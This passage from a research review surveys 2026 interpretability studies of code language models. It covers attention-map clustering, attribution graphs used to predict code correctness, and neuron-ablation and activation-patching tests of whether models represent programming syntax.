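Two studies from 2026 apply newer methods to code models, but test whether the output is correct rather than whether the model uses syntax. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, treated attention maps from StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters as images. A vision model compressed each map, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar maps from the same head. A classifier then used the groups to predict whether StarCoder2 had filled a gap in Java code correctly.

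The classifier was right 55 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did best at judging whether the model had correctly predicted the end of a line, and was not much better than chance on names and text strings. Katzy and colleagues used the syntax tree to find comparable gaps, but they didn't compare the attention maps with the tree. A pattern that predicts success might reflect nesting or how often similar code occurs.

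They also zeroed the heads that most influenced the classifier. Removing a few heads from the 15-billion-parameter model produced a net gain of 271 correct answers on 2,000 end-of-line predictions (13.6 per cent), half of which the model had originally got right and half wrong. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary code if the model is usually right there, since it would have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose.

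Removing too many of these heads made every correct prediction wrong, while removing random heads caused a gradual decline, so the chosen heads matter to the task. Their role is less clear, because performance improved whether the removed heads had pointed to correct answers or to errors.

In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an attribution graph for each line of code generated by Gemma-2-2B-it, a small general-purpose model. These graphs trace how internal features contribute to an output. They trained a classifier on graph properties such as the number of active features and the density of connections. GPT-4o labelled the lines as correct or incorrect.

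The score was AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen incorrect line as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. It reached 79.9 per cent for Python, 68.1 for Java and 72.2 for C++, while the other methods compared scored below 60. The signal transferred weakly between languages. A classifier trained on Java scored 55.4 on Python, not far above the 51.3 for the model's own confidence.

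None of the other methods used simple properties of the line, such as its length or the kind of statement it contains. Longer lines might produce larger graphs and also contain more errors, so these properties could account for some of the result. The graphs also treat attention as fixed, so they can't show why a head attends to one token and not another.

As causal evidence, He and colleagues give an example in which the model wrote `high = mid` in a binary search. Suppressing one feature made it write `high = mid - 1`, which fixed the program. But both lines are valid Python, so the error was in the algorithm, not the syntax.

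### Causal tests of syntax in code models

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, came closer to testing whether the model uses the signal. Wilam ran the kind of removal experiment that *CSP-Atlas* had left to future work, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. He first selected neurons (entries in the output of a layer's feed-forward network) that were active when a construct was present but not when its keyword appeared only in a string, comment or name. The experiment then tested whether zeroing these neurons harmed predictions more for the real construct than for the bare keyword, and by a wider margin than zeroing the same number of random neurons did.

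The table gives the change in the log probability of the correct token for the real construct, minus the change for the bare keyword. A value of −0.054 means the probability fell by about 5 per cent more for the real construct.

| Construct | Neurons zeroed | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| `import` | 72 | −0.054 | −0.007 |
| `try` | 473 | −0.053 | +0.066 |
| `while` | 299 | −0.051 | +0.042 |
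| `assert` | 176 | −0.032 | +0.004 |
| function definition | 86 | −0.018 | −0.009 |
| `for` | 44 | −0.015 | −0.001 |
| `break` | 362 | −0.032 | −0.066 |

Wilam counts the first four as clear successes, the next two as marginal and `break` as a failure. The effects are small, and some random sets had larger ones. The result for `import` is the most convincing, because random sets of similar size had almost no effect. Wilam also reports each construct's effect at the layer where it peaked, which could exaggerate the differences.

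This tests syntax, since it separates a construct from the keyword that introduces it, but it doesn't test whether the model represents the tree. A model can tell a keyword in a string or comment from a real statement by the quotation mark or `#` before it, without any information about nesting.

For constructs with fewer than about 20 selected neurons, zeroing those neurons had no measurable effect. Yet linear probes still distinguished the construct from the bare keyword more than 97 per cent of the time. Wilam suggests that the information is spread over neurons too weakly active to be selected. Alternatively, the model may not use the information for the predictions tested.

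Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, tested ten models with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters for a preference for one programming language's syntax over another's. Each prompt contained a short function and ended with a comment naming the language, so that the next token should be a keyword such as `def` in Python or `fn` in Rust. They ranked heads and feed-forward blocks by how much replacing each one's output with its average output weakened the preference for Rust, C# or PHP. They then patched the top components into a Python prompt and compared the effect with that of patching 30 random sets of the same size.

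The result depended on the number of components. The selected set beat the random ones in 1 of 15 combinations of base model and language with the top 12 components, and in 6 of 15 with the top 40. The prompts mattered even more. On ordinary programs, where the measured position rarely called for a language-specific keyword, the preference fell from about 1.6 (out of a maximum of 2) to about 0.01. A study that removes only the ten best-aligned heads, or measures the effect where nesting makes no difference to the next token, could easily miss a signal that the model uses.

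Kumar and colleagues extracted sets made up mostly of feed-forward blocks, in which attention heads seldom remained. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* likewise attributes 65 per cent of the causal effect in its syntactic transformations to feed-forward blocks. Neither study measured agreement with a parser's tree. But if feed-forward blocks play a similar role in handling nested code, much of the relevant processing happens in parts of the model that have no attention weights to compare with the tree.
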